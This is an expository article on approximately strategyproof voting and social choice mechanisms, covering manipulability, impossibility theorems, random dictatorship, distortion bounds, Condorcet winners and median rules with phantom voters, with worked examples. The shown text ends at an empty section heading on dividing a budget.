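# Approximately strategyproof mechanisms for conflicting preferences: trading social welfare against resistance to misreporting

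## Why combining preferences invites false reports

An approximately strategyproof mechanism is a rule for making a group decision under which nobody can gain more than a small, stated amount by lying about what they want. Economists and computer scientists study such rules because strictly strategyproof ones, under which nobody can gain anything by lying, are rare and tend to produce bad decisions. The subject belongs to social choice theory, which studies how a group can turn its members' preferences into one decision, and to mechanism design, which studies how to design the rules for making such decisions.

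False reports are a problem wherever people who disagree must settle on one outcome, such as when voters elect a president, a town chooses a stadium site, or a company merges many raters' judgements into the feedback that trains a language model. Someone collects reports of what people want and applies a rule to choose the outcome. Anyone who sees that a false report would bring a better result for them has a reason to give one.

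### Terms and measures

A *participant* is a person or group whose reported preferences enter the decision. A *profile* lists each participant's preferences. A *rule*, or *mechanism*, is a procedure that turns the reported profile into an outcome. The outcome may be a single option or a *lottery*, which gives each option a probability of being chosen. A *misreport* is a report that differs from the participant's true preferences, made to get a better outcome.

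A ranking alone does not determine which of two lotteries a person would prefer. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give the example of a voter who ranks a over b over c and must choose between b for certain and a coin toss between a and c. If the three options are worth 3, 2 and 0 to her, she should take b, since 2 is more than the 1.5 she can expect from the toss. If they are worth 3, 1 and 0, her ranking is the same, but she should take the toss. The theory therefore assigns each option a number, its *utility* to the participant, and compares lotteries by *expected utility*, which is the sum of each option's utility multiplied by its probability. *Welfare* here is the average utility of the participants.

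Mennle and Seuken (2015), in *The Pareto Frontier for Random Mechanisms*, set out the definitions of honesty that the rest of the subject needs. Hold everyone else's reports fixed. Write p(x) for the probability that option x wins when a participant reports truthfully, p′(x) for its probability after a misreport, and u(x) for its utility to her. Her gain from the misreport is

the sum, over all options x, of u(x) · [p′(x) − p(x)].

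A rule is *strategyproof* if this gain never exceeds zero for any participant, profile, misreport or utilities that fit the true ranking. It is *ε-strategyproof* if the gain never exceeds ε. The smallest such ε is the rule's *manipulability*.

ε-strategyproofness is only useful if utilities are bounded. Expected utility has no natural unit. Multiplying all of a participant's utilities by a thousand leaves her choices between lotteries unchanged but makes her gain from a lie a thousand times larger. Without bounds, any rule that allows a profitable lie would therefore violate ε-strategyproofness for every ε, and ε-strategyproofness would be the same as plain strategyproofness. Mennle and Seuken therefore keep all utilities between 0 and 1. A gain of 1 is the difference between getting her last choice for certain and getting her first choice for certain, and ε = 0.05 means that no lie gains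 her more than a twentieth of that difference.

The drawback of this fix is that ε is a share of each person's own stake, which nobody can convert into dollars or compare between people. Someone whose livelihood depends on the decision and someone who barely cares may both have a scale from 0 to 1, and a welfare average built on those scales counts them equally.

### Three participants and a tie

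Ana, Ben and Cleo must choose between a, b and c. Ana's favourite is a, Ben's is b and Cleo's is c. They use the *plurality* rule, under which the option with the most first choices wins, and a random draw breaks any tie. Cleo's second choice is b and her last is a. Her utility is 1 for c, u for b and 0 for a, where u is between 0 and 1.

If all three are honest, each option has one vote and wins with probability 1/3. Cleo's expected utility is (1 + u + 0)/3. If she votes for b instead, b wins by two votes to one and she gets u for certain. Her gain is

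u − (1 + u)/3 = (2u − 1)/3.

This is positive whenever u is above one half, meaning she would rather have b for certain than a coin toss between her best and worst options. At u = 0.8, she expects 0.6 from voting honestly and gets 0.8 from voting for b. As u approaches 1, her gain approaches 1/3, and no participant can gain more in any other situation. If the other two participants vote for the same option, the third vote doesn't change the outcome. If one of them votes for the third participant's favourite, an honest vote makes that option win. So with three participants, three options and ties settled by lot, plurality has a manipulability of exactly 1/3.

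That is a large gain, and a bigger group does not necessarily reduce it. If two more people join, so that a and b have two votes each, an honest vote for c leaves Cleo with a coin toss between a and b, worth u/2 to her, while a vote for b gives her u. The possible gain rises to 1/2.

Conitzer and Walsh use the same three-voter example but break ties alphabetically. Honest voting then elects a, Cleo's worst option, and she gains u by voting for b, where u can be arbitrarily close to 1. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, a survey of ways to relax the honesty requirement, note that without money, any deterministic rule that can be manipulated at all has a worst-case gain of 1. If a voter can lie to change the result from y to x, which she prefers, then some utilities consistent with her ranking put x and everything above it close to 1, and y and everything below it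 close to 0. The manipulability of a deterministic rule is therefore either 0 or 1, and a useful compromise at, say, ε = 0.1 has to involve a lottery.

### Why better counting does not help

Plurality counts only first choices, but a more thorough way of counting would not remove temptations like Cleo's. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, who published independently in 1975, proved this result, known as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies to rules in which chance plays no part, at least three options can win, and participants may rank the options in any order. Every such rule is either manipulable or dictatorial, where *dictatorial* means that one fixed participant always gets her favourite among the options that can win.

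Changing the type of ballot doesn't avoid the problem either. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem about games in which the players' actions together determine an outcome. Scoring options out of ten is such an action, and so is ticking every acceptable option. Under any non-trivial procedure of this sort, some voter will sometimes have no way of filling in the ballot that is best regardless of what the others do.

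The idea of the proof is easiest to see with two participants, Ana and Ben, and a rule that neither can manipulate. With Ana's report fixed, the options Ben can bring about by varying his own report are his menu. He must always get his favourite option on that menu, since otherwise he would gain by lying. A short argument, omitted here, shows that Ana's top choice is always on Ben's menu, that the rest of her ranking doesn't affect the menu, and that any option they both rank first wins.

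Suppose that Ana's top choice is x, and that Ben's menu contains x and y but not z. If Ana ranks the options x, z, y and Ben ranks them z, y, x, then Ben gets y, his favourite on the menu. But if Ana pretended that z was her favourite, both reports would put z first and z would win. Ana prefers z to y, so she would gain by lying, which contradicts the assumption. Ben's menu must therefore contain either only Ana's top choice or every option.

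The menu also cannot switch between those two sizes. Suppose that Ben can get only x when Ana names x, but any option when she names y. If Ana truly ranks the options y, x, z, and Ben would pick z, she does better by falsely naming x. So either the menu always has one item, which makes Ana the dictator, or it is always full, which makes Ben the dictator. The result extends to larger groups by induction. Both steps need a third option, which is why a majority vote between two options can be strategyproof without a dictator.

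### What lotteries can and cannot do

The theorem does not cover rules that use chance. Gibbard (1977) studied these in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, starting with three examples that he called unattractive. The first draws a ballot at random and adopts its first choice. The second draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them, using the ballots already cast. The third tosses a coin to decide which of those two procedures to use. All three are strategyproof. In the pairwise vote, for instance, ranking b above a when you prefer a can matter only if both are drawn, and then it can only help b win.

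Gibbard proved that when participants rank the options without ties, every strategyproof lottery rule is a probability mixture of simpler rules. Each simpler rule either responds to only one participant, which he called *unilateral*, or can choose only between two fixed options, which he called *duple*.

His proof also shows what is wrong with plurality plus a tie-breaking draw. Under a strategyproof rule, a participant who only reorders her top-ranked options cannot change their combined probability. But when Cleo moves b above c, the combined probability of b and c rises from 2/3 to 1, even though a stays at the bottom of her ranking. If she values b almost as much as c, she gains nearly as much as she would if 1/3 of the probability moved from a to c.

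Most people would also require *unanimity*, meaning that an option everyone ranks first must win. With three or more options, this rules out most of Gibbard's mixtures. The mixture cannot contain a component that can only choose between a and b, because that component violates unanimity when everyone ranks c first. A component that depends only on Ana's ranking must choose x when everyone ranks x first. Since it ignores everyone else, it must choose x whenever she ranks x first, which makes her a dictator. The whole rule is then a lottery over dictators, and if it treats participants alike, each is equally likely to be the dictator.

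*Random dictatorship* draws one participant at random and adopts that participant's favourite option. It is less dictatorial than it sounds. An option's chance of winning equals the share of participants who rank it first, so a minority of 20% who share a favourite gets it 20% of the time.

Random dictatorship can miss a compromise that everyone would prefer. Suppose two people have opposite favourites, and each values their own at 1, the other's at 0 and a third option at 0.9. Random dictatorship gives each an expected utility of 0.5, when both could have had 0.9. Gibbard showed that if a strategyproof mechanism never chooses a lottery when another would suit everyone better, it must make one person a permanent dictator. He judged all his mixtures "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, but Conitzer and Walsh think some of them are perhaps not entirely unreasonable.

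Two further results rule out obvious fixes. In *The Manipulation of Social Choice Mechanisms that Do Not Leave "Too Much" to Chance*, Barbera (1977) proved that a rule which satisfies a unanimity condition and leaves only limited room for chance is either manipulable or dictatorial. Random dictatorship also has a problem when people may rank options as equal, because the participant drawn may have several favourites. According to *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015), no way of handling such ties keeps the rule both efficient and strategyproof, even under a much weaker version of strategyproofness.

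### Whether false reports do harm

Misreporting is often bad, most directly because a rule can only optimise what people report. The table gives two sets of preferences for Ana, Ben and Cleo. Cleo's preferences are the same in both sets, and Ana and Ben each keep the same favourite.

| | Case 1: c is the compromise | Case 2: b is the compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's utilities for a, b, c | 1, 0, 0.9 | 1, 0.6, 0 |
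| Ben's utilities for a, b, c | 0, 1, 0.9 | 0.6, 1, 0 |
| Cleo's utilities for a, b, c | 0, 0.6, 1 | 0, 0.6, 1 |
| Expected welfare if all vote honestly | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Welfare if Cleo votes for b | 0.53 | 0.73 |

In case 1, c is by far the best option, with a welfare of 0.93. Cleo gains about 0.07 by lying, but the lie removes c's one-in-three chance of winning and lowers welfare from 0.60 to 0.53. The outcome also depends heavily on who is well informed. If Ana, rather than Cleo, knew how the others would vote, she would switch from a to c, and c would win.

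Conitzer and Walsh describe the same danger in a large electorate. If people desert an option because they expect it to do badly, it may lose even though it is widely liked and would have won under almost any sensible rule with honest votes. Nobody finds out, because the ballots don't show how popular it was, and anyone who uses them to draw up better options next time starts from false data. Well-informed voters also cast more effective votes than poorly informed ones, and the effort people put into outguessing each other is wasted even if they all do it equally well.

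Some evidence supports the worry about unequal skill. In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, a master's thesis that reviews this debate, Laiho (2026) cites a finding by Eggers and Vivyan that richer and older voters tend to have the advantage in strategic voting.

Case 2 shows that a false report can also raise welfare. Cleo tells the same lie for the same private gain, but welfare rises from 0.53 to 0.73 because her vote helps elect b, which everyone finds acceptable. Plurality ballots record only first choices, so a truthful vote could not have shown that she found b acceptable.

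Aki Lehtinen uses this effect to defend strategic voting in general. He argues that ranked ballots leave out how strongly people feel, and that voters who are unsure how others will vote tend to shift their votes towards options with intense support. Laiho reports that in Lehtinen's simulations, strategic voting raised average utility under plurality, approval voting (where voters tick every option they accept) and the Borda count (where options earn more points for higher rankings), but also made the rules less likely to elect an option that would beat each rival head to head.

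Dowding and van Hees defend strategic voting on different grounds. They say that giving up on a favourite with no hope of winning is hardly insincere, and that the chance to vote strategically encourages citizens to learn what others want.

Other studies in Laiho's review report mixed results. Kavner and Xia found that strategic voting under plurality greatly lowers welfare in the worst case but raises it on average when every ranking is equally likely. Eggers and Nowacki found that it slightly improves outcomes under plurality and slightly worsens them under instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round. Ianovski and colleagues let a single voter manipulate each of fifteen rules and found that this mostly lowered welfare. But they computed welfare from Borda points, which ignore the intensity of preferences, so they could not have detected the benefit that Lehtinen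 claims.

Strategic voting seems to be sometimes harmless or even useful, and its average effect seems to depend on the rule, what voters know and how welfare is measured. That is little comfort to someone choosing a rule, because in both cases above the organiser receives the same three ballots, one for a and two for b, and cannot tell from them whether Cleo's lie elected the compromise or defeated it. Lehtinen's defence also does not help people who keep answering honestly while others do not. Laiho grants that if voting strategically benefits voters, the rule in effect penalises honesty.

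### Settling for less than full honesty

Lubin and Parkes give five reasons for wanting strategyproofness. Participants do not need to guess what others will do. They do not need to revise their reports when others change theirs. Organisers can give everyone the same simple advice, and nobody is disadvantaged by being less strategic. The designer can predict that participants will be honest, whatever they believe about each other. Analysts can treat the reports as real data about preferences. Some of these reasons have influenced decisions in practice. Officials who replaced a method of assigning pupils to public schools argued that it was fairer if families did not need to game the system.

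They weigh these against the impossibility theorems, the difficulty of finding the best strategyproof rule even where good ones exist, and problems for which no fast strategyproof algorithm gives decent results. They add that strategyproof rules are rare in practice. School systems often limit how many schools a family may list, which makes their rules no longer strategyproof, and the auctions that sell search advertising and US Treasury debt are not strategyproof either. The standard is also extreme, because a rule fails it if one participant can gain even slightly by misreporting on one occasion.

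One might relax strategyproofness by requiring only that honesty be the best policy on average, given what each participant believes about the others. Lubin and Parkes think little of this approach because it gives up most of the five advantages and works only if the designer has guessed those beliefs correctly. Limiting how much a participant can gain by misreporting requires no such guess. The manipulability measure is pessimistic because it is calculated as if each participant knew everyone else's report, so a participant with only a rough idea of the other reports can never expect to gain more than the limit.

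A small gain from lying is tolerable because lying also has drawbacks. It takes time to find out how others will vote and effort to work out the best lie, and some people dislike lying. Lubin and Parkes propose comparing the largest possible gain with these drawbacks. If the drawbacks outweigh the gain, honesty remains the better choice. Plurality does poorly by that test in the three-person example, since the drawbacks would have to matter to Cleo as much as losing up to a third of everything she has at stake. Random dictatorship passes even if lying has no drawbacks, but it often picks the wrong option. Mennle and Seuken showed that the best compromises between such extremes form a frontier that a computer can trace.

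A rule that passes the test keeps much of what makes strategyproofness attractive, including simple advice and usable data. However, Lubin and Parkes compared eight ways of relaxing strategyproofness and found none that removes the need for participants to react to each other's changes. Under an ε-strategyproof rule, a participant who learns that the others have changed their reports may still gain up to ε by changing her own.

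## What full strategyproofness costs in welfare

Suppose ten people must choose one of eleven options. Each has a different favourite, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others. The remaining option is everyone's second choice and is worth 0.9 to each person, so choosing it would give an average welfare of 0.9. Random dictatorship never chooses it, because nobody ranks it first. Instead, it adopts the favourite of one randomly chosen person, which leaves the other nine with almost nothing and gives an average welfare of about 0.1.

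The loss grows with the group, and a hundred people with preferences like these would get only 0.01. (Learning from human feedback has a similar problem: with k raters, a strategyproof method may achieve only 1/k of the best welfare.)

Other strategyproof lotteries do better in this example, including one that ignores the ballots. The last column of the table shows how each rule does if all ten people have the same favourite and value nothing else.

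| Rule | Chance of the shared second choice | Welfare in the example | Welfare if all agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random dictatorship | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Draw an option blindly | 1/11 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| Draw two options and hold a majority vote | 2/11 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Draw a participant and toss a coin between her top two | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The coin toss is strategyproof because a participant who moves another option into her top two pushes out one that she likes more. But when everyone has the same favourite, the coin toss picks a different option half the time. Any strategyproof lottery that can pick the compromise in the example must sometimes reject a unanimous favourite. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, a strategyproof lottery that always adopts a unanimous favourite must draw a participant at random and adopt her first choice, and the compromise is nobody's first choice.

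### The worst case

*Distortion* measures how bad such losses can get. It is the largest ratio, across all profiles, of the best available welfare to the rule's expected welfare. A perfect rule has a distortion of 1. The example shows that random dictatorship has a distortion of at least 9 with eleven options, and this lower bound approaches 10 as the value of the shared choice approaches 1.

With m options, the distortion of random dictatorship is at most m. An option that a share s of participants rank first wins with probability s and has welfare of at least s. Expected welfare is therefore at least the sum of the squared shares, which is at least 1/m, and the best possible welfare is at most 1. This guarantee is weak, since choosing an option uniformly at random gives the same one.

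Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen (2013), in *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting*, looked for strategyproof rules that do better, with each participant's utilities scaled to run from 0 to 1. Majority votes between random pairs of options did worse, with a distortion of order m². To see why, suppose that each of three options is the favorite of a different third of the participants and is ranked at the bottom by everyone else, and that the remaining options give everyone almost no utility. Each of the three loses a majority vote against any of the remaining options, so one of them can win only if the draw pairs it with another of the three. With 20 options, that happens less than 2% of the time.

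With probability 3/4, their own rule picks an option at random. Otherwise, it picks a random participant and then a random option from her top ⌊√m⌋. They proved that this achieves at least 0.37·m^(−3/4) of the best welfare, so its distortion is at most about 2.7·m^(3/4).

The proof first shows that the worst profiles are those in which every utility is close to 0 or 1, so that each participant in effect likes some options and dislikes the rest. If even the best option has few supporters, or if each participant likes many options, the blind draw does well enough. Otherwise, the best option has many supporters who like few other options. Most of them therefore rank it among their top √m, so the rule has a fair chance of drawing it from one of their ballots.

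The bound of 2.7·m^(3/4) is lower than m only when there are more than about 50 options, so with ten options this rule's guarantee is no better than that of random dictatorship.

Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen also showed that in large groups, every strategyproof rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of at least order m^(2/3). The profile behind this result is a larger version of the compromise problem. An example has 1,001 options, including the compromise, and 1,100 participants. A thousand participants each have a different favourite among the other options, care about nothing else and rank the compromise last. The remaining hundred split those thousand options among themselves, ten each. Each of them likes her own ten almost equally, and the compromise only slightly less. Summed over all participants, the compromise is worth nearly 100 and every other option about 2.

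To bound how often a strategyproof rule can choose the compromise, one can assume that the rule treats all participants alike and all options alike, since shuffling the names before applying a rule never weakens its guarantee. If the rule holds a vote between two random options, the compromise is one of them with probability 2/1,001. If it draws a ballot, the compromise cannot have a better chance than any option ranked above it on that ballot, because otherwise the voter would gain by swapping the two. Its chance is therefore at most 1/11 on a hundred of the ballots and 1/1,001 on the rest. Across all these cases, the compromise wins less than 1% of the time, and the expected total utility is below 3 when nearly 100 was available.

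According to *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), a strategyproof rule that Lee proposed in 2019 matches this limit up to a constant factor. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe the rule as a mixture of random dictatorship and a draw from the top m^(1/3) options on a random ballot.

With only three options, the known bounds are much tighter. In large groups, random dictatorship and a vote between two random options each guarantee about half of the best possible welfare. The best strategyproof rule that uses rankings guarantees between 61.6% and 64.1%. The rule that achieves 61.6% adopts a random participant's favourite 47.6% of the time, draws from a random participant's top two 46.7% of the time, and holds a random pairwise vote 5.7% of the time.

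Asking participants how much they like their second choice helps a little. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen found a strategyproof rule that uses this information from a single ballot and guarantees more than 66%. With many options, though, single-ballot rules have the same limit of order m^(2/3) even if they use this information. The limits are less clear for rules that combine this information from several ballots, but Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen proved that none of them can guarantee 94%. If participants may value options equally, no fixed guarantee holds as the numbers of participants and options grow.

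### How much of the loss comes from rankings

Relying on rankings also causes some of these losses. A ranking does not show how much a participant likes her second choice, so a rule that uses rankings will sometimes choose badly even if everyone is honest. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives figures for a different scale, on which each participant's utilities add up to 1. With honest rankings, the best lottery has a distortion of order √m. Plurality has a distortion of order m² in large groups, and no deterministic rule does substantially better.

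At least one strategyproof rule, the *harmonic rule*, has distortion close to √m. It gives an option 1 point for each first place, 1/2 for each second place, 1/3 for each third place and so on. Half the time it draws the winner with probability proportional to these points, and otherwise it draws uniformly at random. A participant cannot gain by lying, because lying only shifts probability from options she likes more to options she likes less. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* bounds the rule's distortion by order √(m log m). Measured by worst-case distortion, a designer who can collect only rankings therefore loses very little by insisting on strategyproofness.

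That is less reassuring than it sounds, because worst cases tend to be profiles whose rankings contain little information. The rankings in the ten-person example are very informative. With honest ballots, the Borda count elects the shared second choice, for a welfare of 0.9, but no strategyproof lottery that treats the options alike can choose it more than half the time.

### Imitating familiar rules

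Adding up utilities on a common scale is somewhat arbitrary, and a designer may prefer a more modest target. In *Can Approximation Circumvent Gibbard-Satterthwaite?*, Procaccia (2010) considered familiar voting rules that elect the option with the highest score and asked what fraction of that score a strategyproof lottery can guarantee on average.

For rules that award points by rank, his mechanism draws a participant at random, then draws an option with probability proportional to its points on her ballot. Under the Borda count with three options, for example, her first choice gets a chance of 2/3, her second 1/3 and her last 0. Each option's overall chance of winning equals its share of all the points awarded. Under plurality, where only first choices earn points, this mechanism is random dictatorship.

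With m options, the construction guarantees at least order 1/√m of the top score. In the worst case, the leading option holds 1/√m of all the points and the others share the rest equally. With 100 options under plurality, the leader then has 10% of the first choices and each of the others has about 0.9%. Random dictatorship selects an option with 1.8% on average, less than a fifth of the leader's share.

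| Rule | What its score measures | Best strategyproof guarantee | Guarantee of a blind draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices | of order 1/√m | 1/m |
| Borda | Points for each rank | just above 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Copeland | Rivals beaten head to head | just above 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Maximin | Support in the option's worst head-to-head vote | of order 1/m | of order 1/m |

A guarantee of one half for Borda is weak, because an average option already gets half the maximum points. The same is true for Copeland, for which Procaccia used the vote between two random options. Under the veto rule, an option gets a point for every ballot that does not rank it last. The construction achieves nearly the full score under this rule, but even an average option avoids most vetoes when there are many options.

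Procaccia conceded that it was hard to present these results as a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, but he pointed out that his lotteries have merits that the ratios don't measure. For example, an option that loses to every rival can never win a vote between two random options.

### When preferences are distances

Random dictatorship looks much better if participants and options are points in a space and everyone wants the winner to be as near as possible. Distortion is then the average distance to the winner divided by the lowest average distance to any option. According to *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023), random dictatorship has a distortion of slightly less than 3, however many options there are.

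To prove this, let o be the best option, and suppose the draw picks Ana, whose favourite is x. Ben could reach x by going through o and then Ana, so his distance to x is at most his distance to o, plus Ana's distance to o, plus Ana's distance to x. Because x is Ana's favourite, she is at least as close to x as to o. Ben's distance to x is therefore at most his distance to o plus twice Ana's. Averaging this bound over everyone who could be in Ana's or Ben's place gives three times the average distance to o.

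As of 2023, researchers knew that the best possible distortion for any lottery over rankings, strategyproof or not, lay between 2.0261 and 3. In this setting, strategyproofness therefore raises distortion by a factor of at most about 1.5.

The ten-person example cannot arise here. If distance is 1 minus utility, all ten people are within 0.1 of the shared second choice and at distance 0 from their own favourites. Nobody can then be more than 0.2 from anyone's favourite, but the example requires a distance of 1. The nearest geometric equivalent places the ten people at the ends of ten equal roads that meet at the compromise. Under random dictatorship, nine of them travel two road lengths, so the average is 1.8 road lengths, compared with 1 if the compromise is chosen. The bound of 3 is useful to a town choosing a stadium site, where people care mostly about distance, but it is much less useful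 if people can detest each other's first choices and still all like the same second choice.

### Finding a Condorcet winner

A *Condorcet winner* is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. The shared second choice in the example is one, since it beats each person's favourite by nine votes to one, but random dictatorship never selects it.

Brandt, Lederer and Romen (2022), in *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes*, proved that with three or more participants, no strategyproof lottery can guarantee a Condorcet winner a probability above 2/m, only twice its chance in a blind draw among the m options. The vote between two random options reaches this limit, and it is the only strategyproof rule that does so while treating all participants equally and all options equally.

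The limit of 2/m is the chance that a random pair includes a given option. Rules that draw from individual ballots cannot guarantee the Condorcet winner a higher probability. Under such a rule, an option's probability depends only on its own positions on the ballots. In some profiles, about half of the options could each become the Condorcet winner if participants kept that option's positions fixed and reordered the others. The rule would have to give all of these options the guaranteed probability at once, so the guarantee cannot exceed about 2/m.

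Raising a Condorcet winner's chance of being chosen also means sometimes choosing a *dominated* option, one that everyone ranks below the same alternative. With eleven options, the random pairwise vote chooses a Condorcet winner 18% of the time, but it can choose a dominated option up to 16% of the time. Brandt and colleagues showed that with at least four options and five participants, no strategyproof rule achieves a better ratio between these two probabilities.

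Allowing a very small chance of choosing a dominated option does not help much either. With ten options, a strategyproof rule that never gives a dominated option more than a 1% chance must be a mixture with at least 90% weight on random dictatorship.

### Protecting only some participants

In *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions*, Lederer (2025) relaxed strategyproofness by requiring it only for participants whose utility functions belong to a chosen set. He argued that in practice people are unlikely to value very different options almost equally, so a designer may be able to ignore some utility functions.

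One of his rules chooses an option for certain if all but k participants rank it first, and otherwise uses random dictatorship. A participant may be tempted to lie when her second choice needs one more vote to be chosen for certain. By voting for it, she gives up a small chance of her favourite but removes the risk that one of the k other participants who don't rank it first is drawn and picks her worst option. With utilities from 0 to 1, she never gains by lying if her utility for her second choice is at most 1/(k + 1). This threshold is 0.5 for k = 1 and about 0.09 for k = 10.

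Another of Lederer's rules chooses any option that a majority ranks first. If there is none, it picks at random, with equal probability, from the options that at least one participant ranks first. Under this rule, honesty is optimal for anyone who values her second choice no more than the average of all the options. If there are eleven options and only her top two are worth anything to her, she meets this condition only when her second choice is worth at most a tenth as much as her first.

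These rules make lotteries more decisive when one option has broad first-choice support. They don't help the ten people in the example, because neither rule can choose an option that nobody ranks first.

Lederer proved that with at least four options and nine participants, no rule can always elect the Condorcet winner and also prevent participants from gaining by misreporting, even if the designer knows how much each place in a ranking is worth to them. With three options, a rule can do both, but only if every participant values her second choice exactly halfway between her first and last.

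Protecting people who are nearly indifferent between their top two options also limits how decisive a rule can be. Suppose a rule must protect participants who value their top three options at 1, 0.9 and 0, and must never choose a dominated option. It then cannot guarantee an option a probability more than about 22 percentage points above its share of first choices. As the second choice approaches the first in value, this margin shrinks towards zero, and the rule becomes hardly more decisive than random dictatorship.

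### The average case

All these guarantees are for the worst-case profile. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, October 2026) studies average welfare instead. It compares all lotteries that award points by rank and choose each option with probability proportional to its points, as in Procaccia's construction. It assumes that participants' utilities are independent of each other and *neutral*, meaning that no option is more likely than another to be popular. Under these assumptions, random dictatorship has the highest expected welfare of all such lotteries. The same is true for several other measures of welfare, including the utility of the worst-off participant.

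Whichever participant the lottery draws does best by choosing her favourite. Her ranking gives no information about what the others want, so they can expect to benefit as much from her tenth choice as from her favourite.

Even the best of these lotteries, random dictatorship, therefore improves very little on a blind draw. In an example with 100 participants and 20 options, each utility is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The participant whose ballot decides can expect about 0.95 and the other 99 can expect 0.5 each, so expected welfare per participant is 0.5045, compared with 0.5 for a blind draw. Always choosing the option with the highest welfare would give about 0.554, so random dictatorship achieves only about 8% of the possible improvement.

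The independence assumption excludes the situations in which a good rule matters most, such as a second choice that everyone shares, camps with opposing views, or an option that is better than the rest. Without independence, Armstrong and Mattei proved only that the best lottery in this class draws a participant and picks one of her top k options with equal probability, for some k. When they simulated participants and options as random points in a cube, some values of k above 1 gave higher welfare than random dictatorship. Their comparison of lotteries also omits pairwise votes, which do not award points by rank.

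In Armstrong and Mattei's simulations, lotteries captured much less of the possible improvement than deterministic rules that elect the option with the most points. The simulations assumed honest ballots, even though the deterministic rules are not strategyproof. Armstrong and Mattei suggest developing rules that blend lotteries with deterministic rules, with a setting that controls how much is left to chance.

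## Asking questions for which honesty costs little

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies when participants may rank the options in any order, but for some questions the organiser can rule out most orders in advance. Someone who wants the office kept at 20 degrees is unlikely to prefer 26 to 23. If the organiser can rely on such patterns, some rules never reward lying and still produce good outcomes. The organiser therefore has reason to examine the form of the question before giving up either honesty or welfare.

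### A point on a scale

Suppose a five-member board has to set a library's yearly budget between $0 and $100,000. Ana wants $10,000, Ben $20,000, Cleo $30,000, Dan $70,000 and Eve $90,000. Their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning each member has one favorite budget and likes other budgets less the further they are from it on either side.

If the board adopts the mean of the five numbers, the budget is 44. Dan can raise it to 50 by asking for 100, and Ben can then lower it to 46 by asking for 0. If the board adopts the median, the budget is 30 and neither exaggeration changes it. Dan's number is above 30 whether he asks for 70 or 100, so Cleo's stays in the middle. He can move the median only by asking for less than 30, which moves it away from what he wants.

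Members can't gain by lying together either. To raise the median, at least one of Ana, Ben and Cleo would have to ask for more than 30, and none of them wants a budget above 30.

The median is also a good choice. Cleo, Dan and Eve prefer 30 to any lower figure, and Ana, Ben and Cleo prefer it to any higher one. As *Peak-Robust Voting Rules* (2026) notes, when an odd number of participants have single-peaked preferences, the median peak is always the Condorcet winner, which no strategyproof lottery can reliably choose when any ranking is possible. If utility falls in proportion to distance, the median also maximises welfare, because any move away from 30 takes the budget further from three people and closer to at most two.

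In 1980, Hervé Moulin worked out which other rules share these properties. According to the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), he considered strategyproof rules that treat participants alike and are *efficient*, meaning that no other outcome would make someone better off and nobody worse off. For n participants with single-peaked preferences, every such rule combines their n reports with n − 1 fixed numbers and picks the median. Researchers call the fixed numbers *phantoms* because they count like votes from imaginary participants. Nobody's report can change the phantoms, so adding them creates no new reason to lie.

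The library board would choose four phantoms in advance. Two phantoms at 0 and two at 100 cancel out, which leaves the ordinary median. Placing all four at 50 keeps the budget there unless all five members want less or all five want more, which might suit a board that wants to protect an existing budget.

Four evenly spaced phantoms, at 20, 40, 60 and 80, produce a budget of 40 in the example, fairly close to the mean of 44. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2019) cites a proof that even spacing stays closer to the mean in the worst case than any other placement. Even spacing also produces the same budget as taking the mean would if everyone exaggerated. Dan and Eve would ask for 100 and the others for 0, the mean would be 40, and nobody could then do better by changing their number. Even spacing is a good choice if people mind large misses disproportionately.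 *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) shows that it has the highest expected welfare of any strategyproof rule if losses grow with the square of the distance and ideal points are equally likely to lie anywhere on the scale.

The guarantee no longer holds if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose Ana wants no stadium, Ben wants a half-size one and Cleo wants a full-size one, but Cleo thinks a half-size stadium would be a waste and would rather have none. The median is the half-size stadium, her worst outcome. If she asks for no stadium instead, the median becomes no stadium, which she prefers.

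An organiser can check whether preferences are single-peaked by asking some participants to rank all the options in a survey that doesn't affect the decision. If someone's second choice is not next to her first on the scale, her preferences are not single-peaked. If each of three options is somebody's last choice, reordering the options can't make everyone's preferences single-peaked, because single-peaked preferences never rank the middle one of three last.

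### Several issues at once

A decision often consists of several questions. The simplest approach is to settle each one separately, using the median answer for numerical questions and a majority vote for yes-or-no questions. This is strategyproof if each participant's preferences on one question do not depend on how the others are settled. An answer to one question then affects only that question, so the argument for a single question applies to each.

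Taxes can link issues that look separate. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo vote on a pool, a library and a park. Ana wants the pool and the library, Ben wants the library and the park, and Cleo wants the pool and the park. All three think building everything is the worst outcome, because the combined tax bill would be ruinous. But each project passes by two votes to one, so the town builds everything. Ana can now also gain by lying. If she votes against the library, it fails, and she avoids the ruinous bill.

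An organiser can find out whether issues are linked by asking participants whether their answer on one would change if another were decided differently. A survey about the winning package would also expose the problem. Participants can vote on linked issues as packages, but ten yes-or-no questions make 1,024 packages, and the impossibility theorem applies again if participants may rank them in any order. It therefore makes sense to bundle only the issues that are linked.

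Separate votes can also lose welfare when the issues are not linked, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much someone cares. Suppose three people vote on three projects, and each project gives a different person 8 points and takes 1 point from each of the other two. Every project loses by two votes to one, though building all three would leave everyone 6 points better off.

### Dividing a budget

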